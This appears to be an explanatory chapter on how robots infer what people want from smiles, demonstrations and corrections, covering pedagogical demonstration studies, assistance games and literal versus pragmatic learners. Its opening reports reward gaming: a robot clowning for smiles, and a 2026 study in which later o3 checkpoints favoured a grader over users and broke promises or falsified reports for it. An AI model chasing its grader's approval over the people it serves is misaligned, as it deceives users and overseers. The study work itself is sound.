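Even with a perfect smile detector, a robot rewarded for the woman's smiles would succeed by doing anything that makes her smile, whether or not it is what she wants. It could bring the right mug, but it could also clown, or nearly drop the mug and catch it. If it were rewarded for the absence of a wince, it could do its clumsy work while she is out of the room. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier system, by Zadok and others, that predicted when people would smile during a task and biased a learner towards whatever made a smile more likely. This was meant to help the learner explore, and it did.

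The pacing dog fell into this trap without any understanding of people. A more capable learner might work out what earns approval and pursue that in new situations. There is now evidence of this in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers.

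A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what people want, as long as the grader rewards what people want. To tell them apart, the researchers made the two conflict:

1. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
2. They wrote a second set with the preferences swapped.
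3. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how far each copy's style followed the grader.

Each set gives users the opposite preference to the grader's, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. The swap lets the researchers compare the two copies to see how much the style depends on what the model believes the grader prefers. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the balance changed much less. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

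Another experiment gave the model a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise, believing the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

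The late version was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, had similar results.

This shows that reinforcement learning can produce a system that puts its scorer's wishes ahead of those of the people it works for. It is less certain how far this applies to a robot that learns from smiles. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The grader in their documents was separate from the users, whereas the woman in the kitchen is both, though her smile and her wishes can still conflict. A small robot trained on a few hundred smiles may also never form any idea of a grader. The finding is more relevant to a robot controlled by a large model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how often such a robot would aim for smiles over the person's wishes.

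The method suggests a test, though. A robot that pursues the woman's smiles will behave like one that pursues what she wants as long as the same actions achieve both, so a tester has to create a situation where they require different actions.

### Two learners and one smile

The remedy, which Cui and colleagues adopt, is to treat a person's reactions as evidence about a hidden reward function that the robot should maximise on her behalf. As with gestures, the robot can apply Bayes' rule, comparing how likely a given reaction to an event would be under each candidate reward function.

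Suppose the robot fumbles the mug on its way to the table, catches it, and sees the woman smile. She may enjoy watching the robot fumble, or she may want her mug delivered steadily and have smiled from surprise or relief.

| | She wants a steady delivery | She enjoys the clowning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a smile after a steady delivery | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a smile after a fumble | 70% | 90% |
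| Value to her of a steady delivery | 2 | 1 |
| Value to her of a fumble | −1 | 2 |

A learner that counts smiles as reward will learn to fumble every time, whichever column is true, because fumbling gets more smiles in both.

The other learner tries to infer which column it is in. If it starts out 5 per cent sure that she enjoys the clowning, the smile raises the probability only to 6 per cent, because she would probably have smiled either way. With these values, it should fumble on purpose only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that she enjoys it, so it carries the next mug steadily. If it fumbled ten times by accident and she smiled at seven, the probability would fall to about 1 per cent, since someone who enjoyed the clowning would probably have smiled at nine. This learner gains nothing from the smiles themselves, because making her smile doesn't change what a delivery is worth to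 her.

The robot can still be wrong about why people smile. If it assumes that a person who wants a steady delivery would smile at a fumble only 10 per cent of the time, two smiles will raise its estimate that she enjoys the clowning to 81 per cent, and it will start fumbling on purpose. Cui and colleagues estimated what reactions mean from data, by paying people according to a score that the researchers knew. But their network received only the face and not the event, so it would interpret the same smile the same way after a steady delivery and after a near miss. Leaving out the event helped the network transfer to a new task, but the event is the best clue to why someone smiled.

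The meaning of a reaction can also change once people know that the robot is watching. Cui and colleagues warn that someone might fake reactions to manipulate the robot. The woman may also start wincing on purpose, with no ill intent, if she notices that the robot slows down whenever she winces. A robot that still treats the wince as involuntary will infer that the mug hurt her or that she dislikes it, when she was only asking the robot to put the mug down more gently.

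## Demonstrations that do a task and show it at once

People can do a task and communicate through it at the same time, just as they can wince on purpose to send a message. For example, a cook washes her hands after touching raw chicken. If a beginner is watching, she may wash them longer and make sure he sees, so that he learns to keep raw chicken away from other food.

The chicken example comes from *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which compared people performing a task with people showing it to somebody. Their later paper, *Communication in Action*, contains a fuller model and is the source of the shoe-tying example.

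### From doing to showing in four steps

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues describe two senders and two observers. Each one after the first reasons about the one before. Recursive models of signalling work in much the same way, but in Ho and colleagues' account the sender also has a task to complete.

The first sender is just doing the task. She knows how the world works, makes a plan that suits her goal and carries it out, which Ho and colleagues call instrumental planning:

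P(demonstration | world, task goal) = Σ P(demonstration | plan, world) × P(plan | world, task goal)

The sum runs over all her possible plans. "World" stands for whatever the observer doesn't know, such as which actions carry a penalty. Good plans are more probable than bad ones. The first factor allows for accidents, such as a slip of the hand.

A literal observer assumes that he is watching this sender, and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

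P(world | demonstration, task goal) ∝ P(demonstration | world, task goal) × P(world)

The second sender knows that somebody is watching. She plans what her actions will do to the world and also what they will do to the literal observer's beliefs. This is belief-directed planning:

P(demonstration | world, literal observer, both goals) = Σ P(demonstration | plan, world, literal observer) × P(plan | world, literal observer, both goals)

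Her two goals are to get the task done and to have the observer believe something. Finally, a pragmatic observer assumes that he is watching the second sender:

new belief(world, both goals) ∝ P(demonstration | world, literal observer, both goals) × old belief(world, both goals)

These equations leave open how the sender balances her two goals. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, give a practical version, in which she earns a bonus whenever the observer's belief in the truth goes up:

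reward for a step = task reward + κ × (belief in the truth after the step − belief before it)

If κ (kappa) is zero, the demonstrator only does the task. Apart from a small discount on later rewards, the bonuses add up to κ times the observer's final belief minus his initial belief. She therefore gains almost nothing by confusing him and then reassuring him, whereas the virtual dog in the praise experiments could collect points forever by pacing up and down.

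### A walk over the rug

Suppose the woman in the kitchen is showing the robot how to carry a mug to the table, and there is a rug beside the route. The robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the rug. In this invented example, reaching the table is worth 10 to her. Each visit to the rug subtracts 1 for effort, and 2 more if the rug should stay clean. The last column, used later, assumes that she enjoys the feel of the rug, which is worth 2 to her per visit.

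| Value of each route | Rug is fine to walk on | Rug should stay clean | She enjoys the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Onto the rug once | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Onto the rug twice | 8 | 4 | 12 |

If the first two columns are equally likely and β is 1 in the noisy-rational rule, a literal observer who sees her step on the rug twice will be 97 per cent sure that stepping on it is fine. If she walks straight past, he will be only 59 per cent sure that it should stay clean, since someone just fetching a mug would usually walk past anyway.

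With κ at 10, she steps on the rug at least once 98 per cent of the time if walking on it is fine, and almost never if it should stay clean. A pragmatic observer who sees her walk straight past will therefore be 98 per cent sure that it should stay clean, even though a literal observer learns little from the same route.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the engineering name for inferring a reward function from behaviour, and its standard form makes the same assumption as the literal observer. If the last column, "she enjoys the rug", has a prior of 10 per cent and the other two columns split the rest equally, a standard method will assign a 62 per cent probability to it after two visits. A robot that adopted this reward function would go out of its way to walk on the rug too.

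A pragmatic observer can also explain the second visit as a demonstration. He puts the chance that she enjoys the rug at 20 per cent, and gives nearly all the remaining probability to the rug being fine to walk on. This assumes that someone who enjoys the rug walks on it for pleasure, and that someone demonstrating expects the observer to consider only whether the rug is fine to walk on or should stay clean. If she knew that a literal observer might suspect her of enjoying it, she should stop after one visit. One visit would leave the literal observer 71 per cent sure that the rug was fine, and a second would lower that to 37 per cent.

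### Which colours are safe?

The main experiment in *Showing versus doing* used coloured tiles instead of a rug. Participants moved a circle across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles carried no penalty. Orange, purple and blue tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. Sixty people took part online, and the analysis included 58, with 29 in each group.

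Everyone first practised working out by trial and error which colours were safe, and then using that knowledge on a different grid. In the main part, Ho and colleagues told both groups which colours were safe. They also told the showing group that a partner would watch their moves without seeing their points, and would then have to cross a different grid. The partner's grid had to be different because otherwise the best demonstration would have been an efficient route to copy.

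The doing group took efficient routes, while the showing group detoured through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Revisits to the same square | 0.10 | 1.38 |

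Entropy is zero if someone visits only one colour and rises as she spreads her visits more evenly. The groups won about the same number of points because extra steps carried no penalty. The game is therefore useful for studying what people do when they can show something without losing points, but it reveals little about how much they would give up to do so.

A simpler experiment in the same paper, with 59 people, had three possible goals and no coloured tiles. Arriving at a goal already reveals which one it is, yet the showing group still took the more revealing route more often than the comparison group (on average, 1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05). They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, a difference the model did not predict.

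The detours could have been noise, since people also wander when they are careless. To check, Ho and colleagues fitted both planning models to each person's routes, letting the ordinary model be as random as necessary to fit them. Adding the observer's beliefs to the model greatly improved the fit for the showing group but did not significantly improve it for the doing group.

### How much more the audience learned

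Ho and colleagues then showed all 464 recorded demonstrations to new people, who each saw one and judged whether each colour was safe. Half of these observers also heard that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours.

| | Odds of a correct judgement | Confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was showing, not just doing | 1.5 times higher | 3.3 points higher |
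| Observer heard that the partner was showing | 1.14 times higher | 3.6 points higher |

Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the sender's better demonstrations. Observers learned more from these even when nobody had told them they were watching a demonstration. Telling them raised their confidence about as much as a better demonstration did, but made them only slightly more accurate.

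The researchers also gave the demonstrations to simulated observers. One started with uncertainty about whether the person was trying to inform it, and it assigned this a probability about 9 percentage points higher for the showing group's routes. The loops themselves are therefore some evidence of teaching, much as doubling back is in the signalling games.

A standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning also came closer to the true reward functions when it learned from showing instead of doing, both with real people's routes and with those of the simulated senders. But Ho and colleagues did not allow the algorithm to give any tile except the goal a reward above zero, so it could not mistakenly infer that the demonstrator enjoyed the rug. Their result is encouraging for designers who know in advance that walking on the floor isn't rewarding in itself, but it doesn't show what an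 unrestricted algorithm would infer from the loops.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives a theoretical argument that designers should expect people to depart from expert performance in order to communicate what they want. A robot that treats every demonstration as a person's best attempt at the task will misinterpret demonstrations that people have changed to teach it.

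### Machines that show each other

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, built artificial teachers and learners that stack blocks in a simulation. A green and a red block might sit side by side, with a blue one further off. A teacher that wants blue next to green could push the blue block over to them, but blue would then be near red as well. Moving the green block to the blue one instead leaves red behind and makes the goal clear.

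To get this behaviour, the researchers gave the "pedagogical" teacher an extra reward during training whenever it could infer its own goal from its movements. The "pragmatic" learner got a similar reward for its own movements. When one demonstration could serve two goals, the ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64 per cent of the time and the pedagogical teacher's 9 per cent.

The learners had to infer which of 35 goals a demonstration was for and be able to reach it. Each score is the product of the two success rates.

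| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, the opposite of the result with people and tiles. The comparison is loose, though, because "pragmatic" means something weaker here. The learner practises making its own goals recognisable but does not model a teacher who wants to be understood. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither machine models the other. No combination of teacher and learner mastered all the goals with fewer than 100 demonstrations per goal, or 3,500 in total, which is far more than anyone would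 give a robot in a kitchen.

### Showing how something works

A demonstration can also teach cause and effect. In the second set of experiments in *Communication in Action*, participants crossed a grid with green "jumper" tiles that sometimes moved them two squares forward instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three times in four, and weak ones one time in four. Participants lost 10 points for each red tile and 1 for each step, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. They all knew which kind of jumper they had. The 39 people in one group only had to reach the goal, while the 41 in the showing group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner watching them could tell which kind it was.

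A jumper can show a partner that she is strong in two ways. She can jump repeatedly so that the partner can count how often she succeeds, or she can try to leap over a red tile. Only someone who expected to succeed would risk the leap, so the attempt is informative even if she lands on the tile. This second method works only if the partner thinks about what she was trying to do.

Ho and colleagues simulated one sender who expected her partner to reason about her intentions and another who expected her partner only to count outcomes. Both jumped more than someone who was only doing the task, but only the first took more risky jumps. The showing group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times higher. The risky jumps are better evidence of planning over beliefs than the loops are, because a risky jump is a poor lesson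 for a partner who only counts outcomes.

This time, adding the observer's beliefs to the model also significantly improved the fit for the doing group, though by much less than for the showing group. When 320 new people watched the demonstrations, those who saw showing had more than twice the odds of judging the jumpers correctly as those who saw doing. Being told that the partner was trying to show them made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest this was because observers had only two possibilities to choose between, so how they interpreted the demonstrations could matter little.

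These adults clearly changed their behaviour to show the task, but there is little evidence that observers benefited from interpreting that behaviour pragmatically. One experiment found a small effect and the other found none.

### Children who watch a demonstration

To find a larger effect on observers, Ho and colleagues turned to earlier studies of children. In one, by Butler and Markman, an adult tidying a table put a wooden block on some paperclips, and the clips stuck to it. Four-year-olds then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. They tried longest to pick up clips if the adult had first said "Look, watch this". When the adult had not said this, the children showed no detectable difference in persistence between seeing him place the block on the clips deliberately and seeing him drop it with an "Oops!"

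The model accounts for this with two effects. A literal observer sees putting the block on the clips as an unexplained detour from tidying up, but a pragmatic observer can explain it as part of a lesson. The pragmatic observer can also give the result more weight, because the adult chose to show it to him. Ho and colleagues call this second effect "inferential amplification".

Addressing a learner amplifies a demonstration only if the demonstration shows something to learn. In a study by Hernik and Csibra, infants watched an adult put an upside-down flowerpot over a banana, and the banana came out peeled. Infants the adult had addressed kept looking longer at later scenes where the pot seemed to have a different effect. If she had not addressed them, this difference soon faded. When the pot did nothing to the banana, addressing the infants produced no detectable difference.

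The third example is the most disputed. Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* that infants copy an odd way of doing something only if it looks like the most sensible option available. In the usual version, an adult switches on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Infants copy this more often when her hands are free than when she needs them to hold a blanket around herself, presumably because free hands suggest she had a reason to use her head.

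*Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013) repeated the head-touch experiment with and without cues such as calling the infant's name. Whether the adult's hands were free made a difference only when she had given the cues. In the model, a literal observer who sees that her hands are free may think the head touch was a mistake. A pragmatic observer reasons that she wants him to think the head is the right tool, so it probably is. When her hands are full, the pragmatic observer becomes more confident that the lamp should go on, and turns it on with his hand as usual.

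Other researchers doubt that infants reason about the hands at all. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* replicated the basic result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But 11 of 15 copied it in an added condition that first familiarised infants with the occupied hands, so the unusual sight may have distracted infants who had not been familiarised with it. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes another explanation, that infants copy best when the adult's posture is one they can manage themselves, with both hands supported on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the results behind this explanation have other interpretations.

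Neither alternative obviously explains why it mattered whether the adult addressed the infant, since the blanket and the posture were the same either way. But addressing an infant might simply make it pay closer attention, a possibility also raised in the dispute over gaze following. The model also came after all these results. Ho and colleagues show that its predictions have the right pattern over a range of settings, so it could explain the children's behaviour, but this doesn't rule out the other explanations.

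### Copying steps that do nothing

Children often copy steps that plainly achieve nothing, which psychologists call over-imitation. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Horner and Whiten first observed it in three- and four-year-olds retrieving a reward from a transparent puzzle box. Adults in several cultures do it too. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out steps they can see are irrelevant.

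This copying is more sensible than it looks if the children are pragmatic observers. A demonstrator has some reason for every step she includes, so a step with no visible use may matter in a way the child can't see yet. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* points out that such copying is a quick way to learn conventions and rituals, whose steps have no obvious physical purpose. Ho and colleagues suggest that their framework could account for over-imitation, but they have not tested this.

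The evidence suggests that communication is at most part of the reason people copy needless actions. In an experiment with 94 children aged five to eight, older children copied more needless actions from a live demonstrator than from a video, which fits a social account (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014, *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*). But they also copied more when the demonstrator made no eye contact, the opposite of what we would expect if they were looking for messages. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the person they copied. It favours a simpler explanation, that people habitually copy everything first and drop the useless parts later.

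A robot should distinguish the actions that do the task from those meant to show something. If a person carrying a mug steps on a rug twice to show that it is safe, a robot that copies everything would step on the rug twice every time it carried a mug. A pragmatic robot would conclude that the rug is safe and cross it only when that was the quickest way.

### What showing costs the sender

Someone who is showing a task while doing it needs a plan for each combination of square and observer's belief, rather than just for each square. With eight possible reward functions, and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 19,448 possible beliefs for every square. Ho and colleagues kept the problem manageable by planning only for a limited set of beliefs that an observer was likely to reach.

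Showing can also get in the way of the task, for example when a parent teaching a child to tie shoes is late for work. In the fitted model, κ averaged 5.3 for the people showing which tiles were safe. This means that taking an observer from complete ignorance (a probability of one in eight) to certainty was worth about 4.6 points to them, a little under half the value of the goal. But κ also averaged 2.6 in the doing group, who had no audience to teach, so it is at best a rough measure of the desire to teach.

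A few words might convey a task with less effort than a demonstration. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein present a model for machines that can influence an observer's beliefs with explicit messages as well as actions.

The model needs so much computation that people probably don't carry it out in full, and Ho and colleagues don't claim that they do. They describe their work as a computational-level account, which specifies the problem people are solving and what a good solution looks like, but not how the mind finds one. They also leave open whether people plan over beliefs with the same mental mechanisms they use for ordinary tasks, or with shortcuts such as breaking the plan into parts.

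A simple rule such as "touch every safe colour, then go back and touch them again" would produce many of the loops even if the demonstrator never considered the observer's beliefs, but it would explain the risky jumps much less well. The clearest test would be a case where following the rule misleads the observer. Suppose the woman knew that the robot suspected her of enjoying the rug. She would step on it once and walk on if she were tracking the robot's beliefs, but would go back and step on it again if she were following the rule.

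## How far to assume that the person is teaching

A robot watching a woman carry a mug across the kitchen often cannot tell whether she is teaching it something, but it still has to draw some conclusion from her route. A literal robot assumes that she is only pursuing the task, while a pragmatic robot assumes that she chose her actions to inform it. The pragmatic robot can learn more if she is teaching, but if she is not, it can infer lessons she did not intend.

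### Two players and one reward function

Researchers often study this choice with assistance games, in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the game roughly as follows:

1. Chance selects a starting state and a reward function. Both players know how likely each reward function was, but only the person learns which one it is.
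2. The person and the robot each act, and each sees what the other did.
3. The world changes, and both receive the same reward.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, with later rewards counting for less.

The robot tries to get the person what she wants without coming to want it too. If it learns that she likes coffee in the morning, for example, it should make her coffee. She gets no extra reward for teaching the robot, but teaching can still benefit her, because a robot that understands her earns more reward for both of them.

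In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies and then a robot makes many more. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.55 to her and a staple 0.45. If she considers only her own output, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.10. A literal robot will infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 49.5. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.1 on her own output and gains 0.5 on the robot's, and the robot interprets her choice correctly without assuming that she is teaching.

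### Pavement and grass

A literal robot can also learn too little. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere walks on it half the time, while someone who is teaching always walks on it, to show that it is allowed.

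The robot starts with even odds and sees a person walk on the pavement. For the literal robot,

P(grass is forbidden | pavement) = (1 × 1/2) ÷ (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

The pragmatic robot reasons that a teacher would have used the grass if she could, so the second likelihood is 0 instead of 1/2:

P(grass is forbidden | pavement) = (1 × 1/2) ÷ (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

If she was teaching, the pragmatic robot is right and the literal robot is too cautious. But if she was just going somewhere and the grass was allowed, the pragmatic robot is wrongly certain that it was forbidden.

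How much these errors matter depends on what the robot does next. Suppose it must lay out a picnic on the grass if that is allowed and on the pavement if not. Choosing the right place is worth 1 and the wrong place 0. The robot can also read the sign at the park gate first, which guarantees the right place but delays lunch, reducing the value to 0.8. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot reads the sign, because it has only a 2/3 chance of being right without it, which is worth less than 0.8. The pragmatic robot lays the picnic on the pavement at once. If the person walks on the grass, both robots use the grass.

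| Average payoff | Person is teaching | Person is just going somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 0.90 | 0.85 |

### A proof in three lines

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in any game where both players receive the same payoff, although some may tie. U is the payoff, H₀ is a person who is only doing the task, and H₁ is one who is teaching. R₀ is the literal robot, and R₁ is the pragmatic one, which they call "pedagogic".

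U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality follows from a definition:

- R₁ is the best possible response to a teacher, so R₀ cannot do better with her.
- A teacher adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as someone who ignores it.
- R₀ is the best possible response to someone who is only doing the task, so R₁ cannot do better with her.

The proof holds even if the person is irrational in many ways, as long as teaching doesn't make things worse with a literal robot. It needs a stronger assumption about the robots, which must respond perfectly to the kind of person they expect.

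The proof doesn't cover the block-stacking machines of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, because their pragmatic learner did not assume that anyone was teaching it. That learner beat the literal one even with an ordinary teacher.

A designer chooses only the robot, so they should compare literal and pragmatic robots with the same person. The ranking, which Milli and Dragan take to mean that literal robots are the safer choice, shows that a pragmatic robot with a non-teacher never does better than a literal robot with a teacher. But part of the gap between those two pairings exists because teachers give better demonstrations. In the picnic example, each robot loses 0.10 when it is wrong about whether the person is teaching, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of the people it meets are teaching.

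That threshold depends on how much value the robot loses by being cautious. If reading the sign takes so long that the result is worth only 0.7, the literal robot loses 0.15 with a teacher and the pragmatic robot loses 0.025 with a non-teacher, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than 14 per cent of people are teaching. If the sign is close by and the result is worth 0.9, the threshold rises to 78 per cent.

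### Robots that watched real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan's data make a better case for literal robots than their proof does. They reused the coloured-tile demonstrations of Ho and colleagues, from people who were either just doing the task or also showing it. A literal and a pragmatic robot each watched the demonstrations and guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. From most to least accurate, the pairings were:

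1. Literal robot, people who were showing
2. Pragmatic robot, people who were showing
3. Literal robot, people who were just doing the task
4. Pragmatic robot, people who were just doing the task

The difference between the first two was not significant, so the literal robot did at least as well even with people who were trying to teach. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers, who behaved exactly as it expected. It must therefore have lost this advantage with real people because they differ in some way from its model of a teacher.

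Not everybody in the showing group behaved like a teacher. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 per cent of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

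Another model mixed the two within each person, so that she followed the teaching model on some moves and the literal model on others. An even mixture fitted the showing group best overall, but the best mixture varied a great deal from person to person. In simulations, the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time when everyone had the even mixture, and 90 per cent when each person's mixture was the one that best fitted a real participant. Even a mixture with only 1 per cent of one model fitted much better than either model alone, probably because people sometimes made moves that have almost no probability under a pure model.

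Neither kind of mixture fully explains the result, since the pragmatic robot outperformed the literal one in both simulations. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown ways people depart from the model, and argue that this is the main reason to prefer a literal robot. Interpreting these routes pragmatically can help a little, as it did for human observers, but the robot's version of pragmatic interpretation did not help.

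Theory doesn't settle how sensitive such inferences are to errors in the model of the person. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function if an adversary chooses the biases. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at worst proportional to the error in the model.

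### When better predictions lead to worse guesses

Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicts people better does not necessarily improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture model, which fitted the teachers far better, and saw no improvement. They show how this can happen with a small numerical example, adapted to gestures in the following table. Three people want a mug and six want a book.

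| | Points at mug | Waves vaguely | Points at book |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the three who want the mug do | 2 people | 1 person | nobody |
| What the six who want the book do | nobody | 2 people | 4 people |
| Both models, if she wants the mug | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if she wants the book | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if she wants the book | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's predictive likelihood is the probability it assigns to all nine gestures, given what each person wanted. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for Model 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for Model 2. Model 1's likelihood is four times as high, as expected, because its probabilities match the real proportions exactly.

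The inferential likelihood is the probability that a robot using the model would give to what all nine people wanted, given their gestures. Pointing leaves no doubt under either model, so only the three waves matter. Starting from even odds, Model 1 gives each want a probability of 1/2 after a wave, and its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model 2 gives 1/3 to the mug and 2/3 to the book. One of the three people who waved wanted the mug and two wanted the book, so its inferential likelihood is

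1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

This is higher than 1/8, so the model that predicts worse infers better. The paper prints the second model's result as (1/3)(2/3)³, which is less than 1/8 and would contradict the claim. The exponent 3 appears to be a typo for 2, and the claim holds.

In this example, the worse model scores higher because the robot wrongly starts with even odds. Twice as many people want the book as the mug, and Model 2 happens to compensate by exaggerating how often people who want the book will wave. If the robot started with the right odds, Model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model 2 only 0.128. A wrong prior cannot explain the result for the coloured tiles, where all eight reward functions were equally common, but other errors in a model can have the same effect. A designer should therefore test a model of people on how well a robot using it infers what people want,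 in cases where the designer already knows, as well as on how well it predicts their movements.

A larger experiment also found that the most predictive model was not the most useful. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The assistant trained with a simulated person, and the researchers compared eight models of that person. The model that best predicted real players had only learned to imitate them, and its small errors accumulated when it built alone. After ten minutes it had finished 41 per cent of the house, compared with 80 per cent for real players. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted players slightly less well but finished 75 per cent, and training with models of this kind seemed to produce the best assistants.

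Real players rated the final assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed others that were wrong in the same way. It learned what corrections imply by practising with a simulated person whose behaviour was reasonably lifelike, and had no explicit rule for deciding whether a player was teaching.

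### A person who cannot get through

The argument for pragmatic robots depends on situations where a literal robot misses what a person is trying to convey. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a cook and a robot preparing one of four recipes, where only the cook knew which one. They compared a literal robot paired with a cook who ignored its beliefs to a pragmatic robot paired with a cook who took its beliefs into account. β is again how reliably the cook picks the better option.

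| β | Right meal, ordinary cook and literal robot | Right meal, teaching cook and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly reliable | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large unless the cook is very erratic. But the cook and the robot both changed, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from the robot. Measuring the robot's share would require pairing the teaching cook with a literal robot, the combination that did best with real people's demonstrations.

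*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a clearer example of what a literal robot can miss. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks. They have stacked one block on another, and each has one block left to place. The person wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a wide shape, which needs both blocks at the side.

Someone who wants the wide shape has to put her block at the side. Someone who wants the L, and builds as if she were alone, is equally likely to put it in either place. If b is the literal robot's prior for the wide shape and she puts her block at the side, then

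P(wide | side) = b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

This is the calculation from the grass example, where b was 1/2 and the answer was 2/3. With a prior of 0.2 it gives only 1/3, so the robot still considers the L more likely and completes it by putting its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and finishes it with a block at the side, so she gets the L either way.

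Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call 2b/(1 + b) an inference ceiling. The formula assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so she cannot raise the ceiling by being more careful. If the prior for the wide shape is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2 and the robot builds the wrong thing for anyone who wants that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, because no move available to the person will correct it.

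A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the L to put her block on top, since a block at the side might suggest the wide shape. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants the wide shape. If she chooses perfectly, one block makes the robot certain, whatever its prior.

The pragmatic robot still does worse with people who aren't teaching. If 20 per cent of people want the wide shape, the results are:

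| People who get the shape they want | Person is teaching | Person builds as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

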